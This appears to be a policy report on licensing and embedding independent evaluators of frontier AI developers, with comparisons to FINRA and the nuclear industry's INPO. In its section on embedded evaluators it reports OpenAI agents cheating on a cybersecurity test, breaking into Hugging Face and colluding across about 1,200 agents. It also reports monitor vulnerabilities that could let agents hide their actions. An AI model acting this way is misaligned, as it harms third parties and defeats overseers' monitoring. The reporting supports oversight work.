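| Independence test | No operational or management dependence on the assessed party; fees at market rates and unrelated to the result | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence; no seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; fees unrelated to the result |
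| Duty on developers | None | None, but from 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law | An audit every year from 2028 |
| What outsiders learn | The agency and legislature get a yearly report on the IVO's methods, governance and funding | The agency publishes auditors' registration details; the client gets the audit report | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days |
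| Loss of approval | Suspension or termination, for example over misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | No approval to lose |

Connecticut's pilot, part of a broader law passed in May 2026, is closer to Fathom's original idea. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Companies take part voluntarily, and a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Kalkar and colleagues' summary does not cover the pilot's independence test, publication rules or grounds for withdrawing approval. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful there. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an evaluator's methods became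 obsolete, a useful condition because the field changes quickly.

AB 1405 became weaker before it passed. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a client only during the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the client immediately after finishing a favourable report, although the general ban on compromising relationships might cover an understanding reached in advance. A waiting period would have had drawbacks in a field with so few qualified people, but it would have been easier to enforce than a general ban.

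California and Illinois seem to complement each other, because California approves evaluators and Illinois requires audits. But California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate IVOs, and the Illinois duty begins that same day, so the first Illinois audits may go to firms that no state has vetted. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that the law depends on "a profession that does not exist". That is a little unfair, since accountants and testing organisations each have some of the necessary skills, though few firms have all of them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the Californian laws as groundwork for later audit requirements.

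### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois Act requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

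The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements, including its own framework. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Governments likewise set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, and experts review them against those targets. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, which gives it a reason to promise less and to word its promises vaguely. A developer that weakens its framework must, however, publish and justify the change within 30 days.

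Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not mention access to the developer's models. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about a safeguard requires testing the safeguard, but a developer could reply that the auditor's job is to check compliance, which documents and interviews can establish. The developer may also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

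Their report must describe the methods, name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest and assess the company's internal controls. This would give the public far more information than the Californian laws do. But the developer redacts the public version, and the copy it must send to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General is also redacted. Another clause exempts any unredacted report held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, although the Act gives officials no clear right to demand one.

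An adverse audit does not stop a release. The Attorney General can sue over a breach and seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, far below the European Union's maximum of 3 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. They may agree with it, but it also requires fairly little of them.

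Anthropic's own proposal is stricter about publication. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and assess whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The evaluator could generally publish anything it liked except confidential information, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

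### Two federal proposals

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", a discussion draft released in June, would instead have CAISI license the evaluators, and it provides for audits twice a year. It would also override some state AI laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits, except those over wilful misconduct.

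When Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the legislation in October 2026, the first was still a bill and the second a draft. Congress has little time to pass either, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their supporters would then have to reintroduce them in the next.

A federal law need not conflict with the one in Illinois. If Illinois officials decide that federal rules on incidents, risks and audits are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, a developer can comply with the state's law by following the federal rules. Overriding state laws instead could remove a stricter state requirement without an equivalent replacement.

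Under federal licensing, evaluators' independence would also depend on that of the licensing authority. The administration has already removed a CAISI director and stopped the institute from publishing its assessments. Officials with that much control over CAISI might be able to threaten to revoke the licence of an evaluator whose findings embarrassed them. Fixed grounds for revocation and a right to appeal to a court would probably help, but the usual conflict-of-interest rules would not, because they address pressure from developers' fees and goodwill.

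Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This is a high bar, because an evaluator could seldom honestly say that a disaster was imminent. In June the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards.

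### A fuller design for licensing

The state laws leave much to regulations that have not been written. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more complete system, in which a designation and oversight body licenses evaluators but performs no evaluations. This body could be a government agency or a non-profit, like the organisation that accredits American engineering degrees. Each licence would cover only defined kinds of work, so an IVO qualified to test AI tutors could not automatically test a model's hacking abilities. IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

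The body would later check the evaluators' work, picking some evaluations at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. An evaluator whose work had minor faults would get a deadline to correct them. One that had drawn unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments, and would lose its license only as a last resort.

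Access would begin with a written plan. Suppose an IVO wants six months of a developer's incident logs to find out whether a safeguard works in practice:

1. The IVO records the question, its methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins.
2. The oversight body decides whether the request is proportionate.
3. If the developer objects, it must offer an alternative, such as a sample of the logs in a secure room.
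4. If the two cannot agree, an arbitration authority decides whether the alternative is good enough, and its decision is binding.
5. If the logs do not exist or the developer still withholds them, the IVO reports what it could not assess.

Without the last step, a developer could benefit from missing evidence. The evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" instead of passing a system merely because it had found nothing wrong. Disputes about the findings themselves would go to a panel of evaluators who had not worked on the case, and any left unresolved would stay on the record.

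Kalkar and her colleagues would give different readers different versions of the report. The developer and the oversight body would see the full report, and so would a regulator or court if the developer had to correct something. A company that uses the developer's model in its own product would receive the findings relevant to that product, without the developer's secrets. The public would see what the evaluator had tested, the overall result and its limitations, and anonymized trends across many evaluations.

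For officials, this is better than the Illinois arrangement because they would not have to rely on a report the developer had redacted. It is arguably worse for everyone else, since Illinois will publish the auditor's actual report, with redactions, and a short official statement gives critics less to examine. Legislators could combine the two by sending the full report to the regulator and publishing a redacted copy.

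The proposal needs several institutions that do not yet exist, including bodies to certify individual evaluators and to validate their methods. Kalkar and her colleagues accept this and want to phase in the requirements. At first, the oversight body would judge applicants on their expertise and quality controls. It would require validated methods for designation only once such methods existed.

### Whose questions the evaluators answer

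Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVO legislation mostly serves the developers' agenda. In their view, laws about frontier models and catastrophes neglect the more common harms that occur when an employer, school or public agency uses AI. They note that the same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need an independent evaluation. An employer will learn little about whether the screening is fair from a test of whether the model can help build a weapon.

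Kalkar and her colleagues also describe what can go wrong when an organisation does not control the information about a system it uses. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. When the state's auditors asked for data, the agency did not provide credible, complete and timely answers, which hampered the audits. They therefore want developers to have a duty to share information with IVOs that evaluate other companies' products built on the developers' models.

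The complaint fits Illinois and the two federal proposals, which all concern models and catastrophic risks. It fits California and Connecticut less well. California's SB 813 refers to AI systems "in operation" and does not limit IVOs to catastrophes, and Connecticut's pilot assesses systems, not models in isolation. The public also has its own interest in catastrophic risk, independent of developers. If a model could help somebody kill thousands of people, a government has good reason to examine it first, especially when there are so few evaluators. Two of the proposal's authors also run an initiative that tests AI in everyday use, so they have an interest in more such testing.

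Their objection to developers controlling the terms of an evaluation is stronger. An auditor who checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote is applying the developer's own standard, even if the framework covers catastrophic risks. Legislators could improve on this by having a public body set the thresholds, without widening the range of risks covered.

### The comparison with FINRA

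On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed instead a single "Frontier AI Standards Body" modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds to supervise brokers. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

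*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan based on FINRA. The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in September did not create a FINRA-style body.

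A single examiner would have one clear advantage over competing IVOs, because a developer could not choose a more lenient rival. If submission became compulsory, the developer could avoid examination only by staying out of the American market.

The comparison is weaker on funding. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can risk offending one of them. A body that relied on a handful of AI developers could lose much of its income if one withdrew, at least while membership was voluntary. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which the public members develop conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift.

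FINRA also works under the SEC, which has long experience of the securities industry. AI has no equivalent regulator, and CAISI is small and has little independence. Without a capable supervisor, an AI self-regulator might amount to an industry association with a testing laboratory.

National security concerns further weaken the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA's examinations do not produce information that is a national security asset, whereas a test of a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack computer networks. An organisation with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which findings to classify, because secrecy tends to spread if nobody defines its limits.

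Under their own design, funders outside the industry would pay for writing safety specifications, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations, for example a defence research organisation working with a civil liberties group. Developers would have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not keep paying while quietly withdrawing access. This would protect evaluators better than an industry board with a public majority, since a developer can use access to influence a body even without a vote on its board.

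### Would evaluators compete by being lenient?

Under the Californian and Illinois laws, a developer can choose and pay its own evaluator. The more a good report is worth to developers, the harder they will look for a lenient evaluator. The early draft of SB 813 made a good report very valuable, because certification would have created a presumption that helped the developer in court. Removing that presumption took away much of the temptation to seek leniency, but also much of the reason to hire an IVO. Any voluntary scheme faces this difficulty, because the reward that persuades developers to take part also gives them a reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

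Illinois does not need to reward developers for being audited because its audit is compulsory. A developer there would still prefer a clean report, since a bad one goes to the Attorney General.

Supporters of licensing can reply that an IVO would not risk its whole business to please one client, because if the state revoked its designation, it would lose the status that attracted its other clients. This argument holds only if the authority would notice the leniency and be willing to act. In Gujarat, many auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their certificates for doing so.

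California's agency might well not notice that an IVO is too lenient. An IVO's yearly report to the state covers its methods and funding but not its findings, and the law does not provide for anyone to repeat its tests. The agency can consider conduct that casts doubt on an evaluator's "integrity, objectivity, or competence", which is broad enough to cover leniency, but somebody has to bring it the evidence. AB 1405 allows the public to report misconduct by registered auditors, but the auditors do not have to give their reports to anyone except the client. In Illinois, researchers and rival firms will be able to compare published reports and may spot a lenient auditor, but the state will have no licence to revoke.

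Lawsuits could provide another check on evaluators. A developer that relies on an audit in a California court must expect the other side's lawyers to look for weaknesses in the audit. The federal discussion draft would reduce this pressure on evaluators by protecting them from claims of ordinary negligence. Small evaluators need some protection, because a developer could threaten an expensive lawsuit over an unwelcome finding. Congress could protect them from lawsuits by the companies they evaluate, but not from lawsuits by people harmed after a negligent evaluation.

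An authority with few evaluators may also hesitate to revoke a license, and Connecticut's pilot allows only five. This makes the lesser penalties that Kalkar and her colleagues propose more credible, and random checks would give the authority evidence to justify them. The researchers also propose paying for evaluations through a common fund so that developers no longer choose their evaluators, but that would need new legislation. Random checks may not need it, because California's agency has until 2028 to write its procedures for suspending an IVO and could probably include them.

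## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Illinois will not require its first audits of AI developers until 2028, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving embedded evaluators access to their internal systems and staff under private agreements. Anthropic gave the testing non-profit METR wider access than OpenAI gave any of its four evaluators. But when METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

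### Short visits before September 2026

Outsiders had tested unreleased models for years. OpenAI dates its support for such work to the launch of GPT-4. Most of these evaluators sent a model prompts and studied its answers, which revealed little about how the company itself used the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that much of the risk depends on this internal use.

METR had already done some short jobs of this kind. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, as METR reported in March 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk.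 Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later, so METR evidently did not lose its position by publishing an unwelcome finding.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examine its records. They initially had two days on site and six in total, according to Mother Jones. METR's income did not depend on OpenAI's approval, but the short visits limited what its staff could check. The three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described these agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

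The inquiry still uncovered facts that Hugging Face could hardly have discovered from its side. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

METR and Redwood also ran a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each, to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten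 weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

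On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The voluntary accord seems to commit companies to less than Altman had promised, because a company could partner with an outside auditor without giving that auditor access close to an employee's.

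The next day Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo proposed that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public reports.

### Anthropic's terms for Accenture, METR and SecureBio

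In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, while non-profit evaluators would use their own funds. Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

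Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, which Anthropic (2025) announced with a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets similar criteria, stating that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to claim that it does not depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to want Claude to sell, and a damaging report could hurt sales.

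Anthropic gave METR very different terms on 15 October. It gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, CNA reports. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, outside those categories, Anthropic's employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

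Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The evaluators may therefore have had some bargaining power.

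The company is developing three tiers of access:

- *First tier.* Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- *Second tier.* They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- *Third tier.* They get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR was the only evaluator at this level in October.

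SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that had four days with Astra, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could stop it from publishing, even though Anthropic's own list of what evaluators need includes freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

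Accenture's position also looked weaker in October than in September. Anthropic had originally described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but it now said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

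The three say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him on his final call that it no longer trusted him because he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

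OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with a third-party AI safety organisation. OpenAI declined to argue the details in public, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

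An outsider cannot settle this from the two accounts, and both may be partly true. The researchers could have broken a real confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Whatever happened, other employees now have reason to fear that they could be fired for talking to an outside evaluator without approval.

Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but the following month OpenAI named METR as one of four evaluators.

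### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. The four organisations have different jobs:

- *Apollo Research* will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
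- *METR* will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to another test of its monitoring system.
- *Transluce* will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies in the later stages of training.
- *Goodfire* will study models' internal workings during training, to help find and correct faults.

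Apollo's agreement follows the approach in its September principles. OpenAI claims that training gave its models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo tries to verify or disprove each claim, so it can reach a clear answer, but only on those four. It will publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement also limits Apollo to specific models and evaluation periods.

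METR has more freedom within its subject. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only on the one training run and with the access and resources OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer would suggest that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another would give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

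OpenAI's rules on conversations attracted the most criticism. Apollo can suggest employees it wants to talk to, but OpenAI decides who may talk. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report something in confidence would therefore have to identify themselves to the company or say very little. Few employees would probably risk identifying themselves after the October dismissals.

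Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it finds. If the records are missing, it must ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public may not learn what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that might contradict its own account.

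### The two companies' terms compared

The table compares the best-documented arrangement at each company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about specific models and periods |
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Money and resources | METR takes no fees from AI companies; Anthropic supplies hardware and office space | OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for tests |
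| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Information the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
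| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms look better for the evaluator on most of these points. Its exclusions are a fixed list, whereas OpenAI can decide case by case that something is too sensitive or difficult to provide. OpenAI's promise not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable is welcome, but outsiders would have trouble checking it because a document can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive.

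OpenAI has a better record in one respect, because its evaluators are research organisations and none is known to have a business partnership with it on the scale of Accenture's with Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio, ITPro and Mother Jones do not report whether OpenAI pays any of the four evaluators, which readers would need to know to compare the companies fully.

Neither company appears to have offered its evaluators independent arbitration of disputes over access or redactions, which Kalkar and her colleagues propose for licensed evaluators. An evaluator who disagrees can complain in public or leave. None of the evaluators can delay a model's release, and the company decides what to do about any serious fault they find.

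### What METR asked for and what it obtained

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR published proposals for how developers should treat outside assessors. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. For assessments of a model's alignment, it also wanted assessors to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

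Anthropic met much of this. Its employees can talk to METR fairly freely, though this permission doesn't guarantee that the company won't ask what they said. METR's staff use internal tools comparable to those of the company's risk teams. OpenAI did less, and acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

METR has also gained more freedom to discuss redactions during 2026. The companies that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In OpenAI's summer pilot, METR could not independently disclose redactions. By November, it could tell readers that Anthropic had cut material from a report and whether its findings depended significantly on that material.

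Anthropic used that right in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

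Anthropic's reason is credible. Anyone who learned exactly how the company uses AI to speed up its research could copy the method, and a faster race among developers would be dangerous. But readers would need the same facts to judge whether METR is right. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might read it differently. For now the public has to rely largely on METR's judgement. METR's critical review in May is a fairly good reason to trust it, but doesn't replace seeing the evidence.

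The redaction right also seems wider than the one Anthropic described in October. The company described narrow, predefined categories then, but according to the November report it could redact "any non-public information". Perhaps this assessment had separate terms or the categories are broader than described. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the contract's wording.

### How much assurance this access can give

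The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* offer a scale for judging these arrangements. At each higher level, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company:

- At *AAL-1*, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge a particular system.
- At *AAL-2*, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company.
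- At *AAL-3*, they take still fewer assumptions for granted.
- At *AAL-4*, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

The January 2026 paper recommended that all frontier developers start at AAL-1, the level the best existing audits had reached, and that the leading ones move up to AAL-2 soon. Its many contributors included staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some evaluators helped write the scale that others may use to judge them.

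METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears to come close to AAL-2. METR's staff can examine internal systems, talk to employees and report on company practices as well as on a model. Six people may still be too few for the company-wide assessment that AAL-2 requires. A full audit would also cover subjects such as information security and how the company makes decisions about safety.

Apollo's agreement is harder to place on the AAL scale. OpenAI is giving Apollo unreleased models, training data and records from training runs, far more than outside testers normally see. But Apollo will judge only four claims about specified models, which is closer to the narrow scope of AAL-1. OpenAI must also confirm some of the interview evidence, which makes Apollo's published findings more dependent on the company's own statements.

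Neither arrangement comes close to AAL-4. Evaluators who use the company's computers and see only what it agrees to show them may catch a lie, but they cannot rule out that the company has hidden something important elsewhere.

### The company's control and the evaluators' evidence

Critics think the companies' control over the terms matters more than the access they give. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator and often approves the individual members of a research team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

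Korbak believes OpenAI is quietly retreating from Altman's promise of employee-like access. He has a personal dispute with the company, but the published terms support him, since an employee does not normally need permission to talk to colleagues. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. A cautious start is reasonable because these organisations will see unreleased models and valuable code. But Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier, so OpenAI could have offered more.

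Some objections apply to both companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, answers that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that "[s]ix people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A more basic difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangements.

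The evaluators have already found faults that outsiders had little chance of finding. Sending prompts to ChatGPT could not have revealed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it repaired them. If so, the pilot was useful even though the public saw only a summary. The same goes for METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring system in March. These faults might have remained if both companies had waited for a law to settle the terms.

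A company that controls the terms of an evaluation can keep evaluators away from certain questions and hide the evidence for their answers. It is harder for the company to get a competent evaluator to endorse something false, particularly if the evaluator takes no fees and can publicise the limits on its work. A critical finding from an embedded evaluator deserves considerable weight because the evaluator reached it despite those limits. A favourable finding deserves less, especially if the company chose which claims to have evaluated or withheld much of the evidence.

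*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. By early December 2026, METR's November report was the main published result of the new arrangements. Apollo had not announced when its four months at OpenAI would start. Even if they started on the day the arrangement was announced, they would last until mid-March 2027.

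## Consortia of firms, evaluators and governments

Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own terms for outside evaluators. Firms can instead create and jointly fund a body that inspects them all. American nuclear utilities did this in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still inspects every utility's nuclear plants. AI developers, evaluators and governments have formed separate consortia, but none is known to inspect its members.

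### How INPO works

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that obeying regulations was not enough. It wanted the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991).

INPO has little formal independence from the nuclear industry. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its board at the time had 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The board approved members' dues, which were based on their number of sites and reactors and supplied most of INPO's $81.6 million budget. The industry helps write INPO's standards and lends it staff, with about 60 on loan in January 2026 alongside 300 permanent employees (Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). In 2006, the industry also sent more than 600 people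 on short assignments, many to inspect other companies' plants.

INPO nevertheless puts a good deal of pressure on its members. Its teams visited each plant about every 17 months around 1991. They judge plants against objectives that often exceed legal requirements. INPO gives the utility a written report and a numerical rating, both confidential, and later checks whether the utility has fixed the problems.

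The chief executives must then attend a meeting with one another about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with both coal and nuclear plants, said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors and was less sure about two of his coal units.

If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the utility's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, INPO had never done so. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities sponsor, may read the evaluation reports for anything that affects a plant's insurability. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's practices also help insurers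 decide whether to cover a reactor and what premium to charge.

INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. That authority belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, inspects them and fines companies that break its rules. If INPO finds a defect that a utility is legally required to report but has not, INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of it, so members cannot use INPO's confidentiality to hide the defect.

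### Did it make plants safer?

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

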